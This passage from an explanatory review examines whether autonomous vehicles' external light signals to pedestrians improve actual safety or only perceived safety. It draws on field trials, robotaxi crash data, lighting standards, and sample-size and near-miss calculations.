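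The timing of the signal may matter more than its wording. An early signal gives people time to check the vehicle's motion, and the second failure in Leeds suggests that some learn to do so. But an early signal also makes people set off sooner, so it is safer only if they use the extra time to look.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect automatic emergency braking to reduce the harm if a pedestrian steps out in front of an AV that has wrongly signalled that it will stop. They expect the benefit to depend on how early the AV can detect that she is about to cross. Braking would not help if the AV has failed to detect her at all, or if the danger comes from a vehicle in the next lane that has no such system.

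## What is known about feeling safe and being safe on real streets?

Tests with real AVs measure how confident or safe pedestrians feel in front of them, and crash records show how often robotaxis injure people. The tests and crash records cover different people in different places, so they cannot show whether a signal that reassures pedestrians also protects them.

Field tests are fairly rare. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 recent studies of how AVs communicate with pedestrians, and only three are field experiments. One of the three, by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), compared text, symbols and lights on AVs that did not always yield. It covered crossing decisions, comprehension and perceived safety, which together can help distinguish a useful signal from one that simply encourages people to cross.

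### A real AV at a zebra crossing

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 32 people at a zebra crossing on a Spanish university campus. The car drove itself at 30 km/h with a backup driver on board. In half of the main encounters, a light strip on its bumper glowed red while it cruised and turned green when it began to brake. The car braked either gently from 40 metres or twice as hard from 20 metres.

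Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round when told to, and crossed when they chose. The car did not stop in the first run, so participants could believe that it might not stop later. It stopped in the next four encounters. After each of these, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would yield. The averages below are calculated from the published counts of answers.

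| Braking | No light | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Early and gentle | 5.25 | 6.16 |
| Late and harder | 4.69 | 5.31 |

The light raised people's confidence with both kinds of braking, but it made them step into the car's lane earlier only when the car braked gently. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that people give a car's motion more weight than the light when the motion looks risky.

The timing of the light could also explain this result. A car that brakes evenly from 30 km/h takes about 9.6 seconds to stop over 40 metres and 4.8 seconds over 20 metres. In the late-braking encounters, the light stayed red until the car was 20 metres away, so pedestrians had half as much warning that it would stop. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the late signal from the effect of harder braking.

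Izquierdo and colleagues also do not report a direct test of whether the light's effect on crossing differed between the two kinds of braking. With 32 people, one effect could be statistically significant and the other not, even if they were similar in size. Even the harder braking was mild, at 1.7 m/s², so the experiment provides little evidence about emergency stops.

At the end, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about meeting AVs as pedestrians than before. The light may have contributed, but so may the four safe stops and the ride that every participant took in the car as a passenger.

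### A signal that many people missed

In France, a test with younger and older adults found no significant effect of the AV's signals on participants' feelings. Sahaï, Puscasu and Métayer (2024), in *Age-Based Differences in Pedestrians' Feeling of Trust and Safety*, had 34 people cross repeatedly in front of a real AV on a fenced track, 19 by day and 15 at night. The car either gave no signal or showed a glowing hourglass on two front displays. At night, it sometimes projected cyan brackets onto the ground around itself instead. The researchers did not mention the signals beforehand.

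Participants rated how safe they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. By day, the average was 5.38 without a signal and 5.59 with the hourglass. At night, it was 5.11 without a signal, 5.14 with the hourglass and 5.62 with the brackets. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals either.

This is weak evidence that signals do not help. The car showed them only when it was stopped or nearly stopped, and it was approaching both a stop sign and a crosswalk, so people had good reason to expect it to yield anyway. Only 20 of the 34 noticed the hourglass. The daytime comparison excluded people who had missed a signal, which left 12. With so few people, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual changes. The test of the night-time ratings treated ratings from the same people as if they came from different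 people, which usually makes real differences harder to find.

Many people who saw the signals did not understand them as intended. Only three of the 13 daytime answers about the hourglass mentioned yielding, and only two of the 12 answers about the brackets did. An hourglass could suggest that the pedestrian should wait.

Older adults reported more trust than younger ones (5.99 against 5.41), but the two groups felt almost equally safe (5.54 and 5.50). Sahaï and colleagues suggest that the older participants may have known less about how automated cars can fail. Most of the older adults (12 of 15) also took part by day, while most of the younger ones (12 of 19) took part at night.

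### Why virtual and real results differ

Perceived safety rose much more in the virtual reality study by Colley and colleagues, by about one point on a seven-point scale. That study also used a late signal, so timing cannot explain the whole difference.

One likely reason is that signals are easier to notice in virtual reality, where a designer can make a light as clear as she likes and participants often know that the experiment is about it. On the French track, half of the older adults missed the hourglass in daylight. Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) measured visibility separately in *Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*. Their 20 participants stood beside a test track and raised an arm when they could make out the light band, when they noticed the car slowing, and when they felt safe to cross.

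Real cars also provide more information without a signal. At night, some of the French participants listened to the engine to tell whether the car had stopped. If people can already tell that a car is yielding, a light can do less to reduce their uncertainty.

The risk also differs, although researchers who use real cars reduce the danger with backup drivers, low speeds and gentle braking. Participants who know about these precautions may feel safer than they would on an ordinary street, so a signal may do less to increase their sense of safety.

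Tran and colleagues report that laboratory and virtual reality studies often use objective measures such as reaction time, while tests of physical prototypes in traffic often rely on ratings. A signal could speed up people's reactions without changing how safe they say they felt.

Some field tests find larger effects. *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Alhawiti et al., 2024) found that people were more willing to cross when a display was clearer. Everyone in the follow-up experiment was willing to cross when shown a green light, a robot sign and a countdown timer. Understanding rose along with willingness, which fits the French result, where few people understood the signal and ratings barely changed.

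### What AVs on the road show pedestrians

Most of the experiments tested a signal that means "I am yielding". AVs in commercial service often show something else, or nothing.

Waymo added a dome of LEDs to the roof of its cars in 2020, mainly to help riders find the right one. According to Tran and colleagues, by 2023 the dome also displayed yellow and green icons to warn of people crossing or getting in and out, and it could alert cyclists that a door was about to open. Zoox has used only coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself, but they do not show pedestrians whether it will stop.

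Baidu and Pony.ai, which run robotaxis in China, rely mainly on the vehicle's motion to communicate with pedestrians, though their cars may also be marked. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese robotaxi zone where every AV had a rooftop light that showed it was in automated mode.

A few companies have tried more expressive designs. Navya and Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji. Tran and colleagues describe how researchers and carmakers propose a wide range of signals, companies put a few simple ones on the road, and regulators permit fewer still.

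As a result, much of the experimental evidence concerns signals that pedestrians rarely see. Researchers know a fair amount about how people react to a pulsing band that means "yielding", but much less about how pedestrians interpret an icon on the roof of a Waymo.

### What standards and lighting rules ask for

The newest international document is ISO/PAS 23735:2025, which gives ergonomic guidance on how AVs should communicate visually with people outside them. Tran and colleagues list it along with older standards and general lighting rules, including these:

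| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 23735:2025 | International guidance | Ergonomics of external visual signals |
| SAE J3134 (2019) | Recommended practice | Lamps that show a vehicle is driving itself |
| Singapore's rules for AV trials | Law | Distinctive lighting for automated mode |
| Chinese national standard (2023) | Draft | Specifications for automated-mode lamps |
| FMVSS 108 (United States) | Law | Permitted colours and flashing patterns of vehicle lamps |
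| UN Regulation No. 149 | Regulation | Symbols projected onto the road, which must be white |

Some designs that did well in experiments would conflict with these rules. Where the UN regulation applies, an AV could not project the cyan paths that Yue and colleagues tested in a virtual shared space, or the brackets from the French track. A 2018 ISO report also recommends that AVs avoid giving pedestrians guidance, and a sign that says "Walk" would conflict with that recommendation. Sahaï and colleagues chose their signals with this advice in mind.

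Tran and colleagues describe these documents as dealing with how a signal looks and what it communicates. They mention no requirement in them for a manufacturer to show that its signal reduces collisions. The closest item on their list, an ISO project registered in 2021, covers methods for evaluating how road users behave when AVs communicate with them, but would not assess injuries.

There is a reasonable case for setting basic rules for external interfaces without proof that they prevent collisions. Tran and colleagues compare these interfaces with turn signals, for which regulators closely control colour, visibility and blinking rate but leave manufacturers some freedom over style. A shared code can reduce confusion even if nobody has measured how many lives each detail saves. But a signal's compliance with such rules shows only that people can see and recognise it, which is not evidence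 that it prevents collisions.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, according to a company analysis reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The 82% covers injury crashes of every kind, including those between cars. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the estimated human rate over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. They estimated the human rate from police crash reports and mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and locations.

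This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, but the comparison has weaknesses. Some minor injuries are never reported to police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless researchers correct for it. A rate per mile also doesn't account for how often cars encounter pedestrians, and a robotaxi may encounter more or fewer of them per mile than the average car on the same roads.

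We cannot tell from the record what the roof display contributes. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in their displays, sensors, reaction times and driving style, and they are not affected by alcohol or fatigue. Any of these differences could explain fewer injuries. The total could look much the same whether the display helped a little or did a little harm. To find out, Waymo would have to compare its own cars with the display on and off.

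### How safe people feel near robotaxis

People may feel less safe near an AV simply because they know it is one. *Autonomy bias* reports an experiment in which 1,133 people in British Columbia each rated eight clips of pedestrians and vehicles at a crosswalk. Every clip showed a human-driven car, but the researchers described the car as self-driving in a random half of each person's clips. On average, people rated the encounters in those clips as slightly less safe and comfortable. Because only the label differed, the gap came from what people already believed about AVs.

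The average difference was small and opinions varied widely, but the result is still a reason for caution when comparing people's feelings with crash records. Someone who rates a robotaxi as unsafe may be judging the technology in general, and a good crash record will change her rating only if she knows about it and believes it.

Direct experience might change such attitudes. Chang and colleagues asked 33 people to spend 20 minutes crossing a road with no traffic light as often as they safely could. The road carried ordinary traffic and commercial robotaxis, plus an additional AV from Pony.ai that drove back and forth with a safety driver who never intervened. Participants rated their trust in AVs before and after.

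Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but in their model the overall change from before to after was not significant (p = 0.2). The change did depend significantly on how people answered questions about interacting with AVs, such as how safe it felt to cross in front of one. People answered these questions only at the end, so a rise in trust could have influenced their answers.

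Chang and colleagues also found that people who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking at the traffic, trusted AVs more. They suggest that these people came to trust the AVs because the AVs always responded safely to such mistakes. If so, safe driving by AVs could encourage pedestrians to take less care when crossing. But the final model included only higher overall trust among error-prone people, not a larger rise in trust, so they may already have trusted AVs more when the study began.

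Some researchers have predicted that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable near AVs and take more risks. In *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, Hulse studied both predictions in London by surveying 267 people and observing 330 near automated shuttle pods in a shared space. The survey asked about imaginary encounters, so it cannot show whether the people who felt less vulnerable were the ones who took more risks near the pods.

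### How many encounters a safety test would need

The direct way to test whether a signal prevents harm is to switch it on or off at random across encounters and count what goes wrong in each case. This is difficult because serious events are rare.

Suppose that a serious conflict happens once in 100,000 encounters without a signal, and that the signal halves the rate to once in 200,000. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of encounters needed in each group is approximately

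$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2}\right)}{\left[\ln(p_1/p_2)\right]^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 300{,}000}{0.480} \approx 4.9 \text{ million}$$

We would expect about 49 serious conflicts in 4.9 million encounters without the signal, and about 24 in the same number with it. With much smaller samples, we could easily miss a real halving. If each participant in an experiment had 20 encounters, the two groups together would need about 490,000 people, whereas the crossing trials in Spain and France had 32 and 34 participants.

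If the signal reduced serious conflicts by 10% instead of half, each group would need about 149 million encounters for a study to detect the benefit.

A large robotaxi fleet could collect this much data. With a million suitable encounters a week (an invented figure), detecting the halving would take about ten weeks. If collisions happened once in 10 million encounters, detecting a halving in their rate would take 100 times as many encounters, or about 19 years.

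These figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if every encounter were independent. Many encounters would involve the same crossings and people, so each would add less information. People would also learn from the cars with signals and might then react differently to the cars without them. One solution is to compare whole districts instead of individual cars, but that would further reduce the number of independent comparisons.

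### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses are more common than collisions, so researchers can study them with less data. If a near miss happens once in 1,000 encounters, researchers need about 49,000 encounters in each group to detect whether that rate has halved.

A common measure is time to collision, which is how long the vehicle would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept its current speed. For a distance $d$ and a speed $v$, it is

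$$TTC = \frac{d}{v}$$

Izquierdo and colleagues give an example in which a participant stepped into the lane when the car was eight metres away and moving at 17 km/h. The time to collision was only about 1.7 seconds, but the car was already braking and was going to stop. Time to collision ignores braking, so it can make a well-controlled stop look like a near miss.

Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there, avoids this problem because it is based on what actually happened and needs no assumption about speed. Ye and colleagues used it to identify serious conflicts in their two-lane experiment. However, it is not very informative when an AV brakes hard, stops just short of a pedestrian and waits for her to leave, because the car reaches her path only much later.

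A third measure compares when the pedestrian and the car would arrive at the same spot. Sun and colleagues used it to find 275 close interactions in drone recordings of German junctions, where the predicted arrival times differed by less than three seconds. If a pedestrian would arrive in two seconds and a car in four, the encounter counts, even though she might be well clear by the time the car got there. The measure is good at finding encounters in which people have to negotiate, but many of these encounters are not dangerous.

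These measures don't describe how the encounter looked to the pedestrian, so Izquierdo and colleagues also calculated how large the car appeared from the kerb and how quickly its apparent size was growing. A car and a bus with the same time to collision can look quite different. Comparing such measures with ratings from the same encounters could show when people's fear matches the vehicle's approach.

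Near misses are a good substitute for collisions only if a signal affects the two in the same direction and by a similar proportion, which it may not. For example, a light band could prevent many awkward moments in which the pedestrian and the AV both start and stop, but occasionally lead someone to step out in front of an AV that has not detected them. The near-miss count would fall even though the risk of a death rose.

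Thresholds based on human drivers may not suit AVs either. An AV that controls its braking precisely might routinely stop closer to people than a careful driver would, with no greater chance of hitting them. Pedestrians could still find this frightening. Researchers would need to check, for each kind of vehicle, how often near misses of a given severity turn into collisions, which requires the collision data that near misses were meant to replace.
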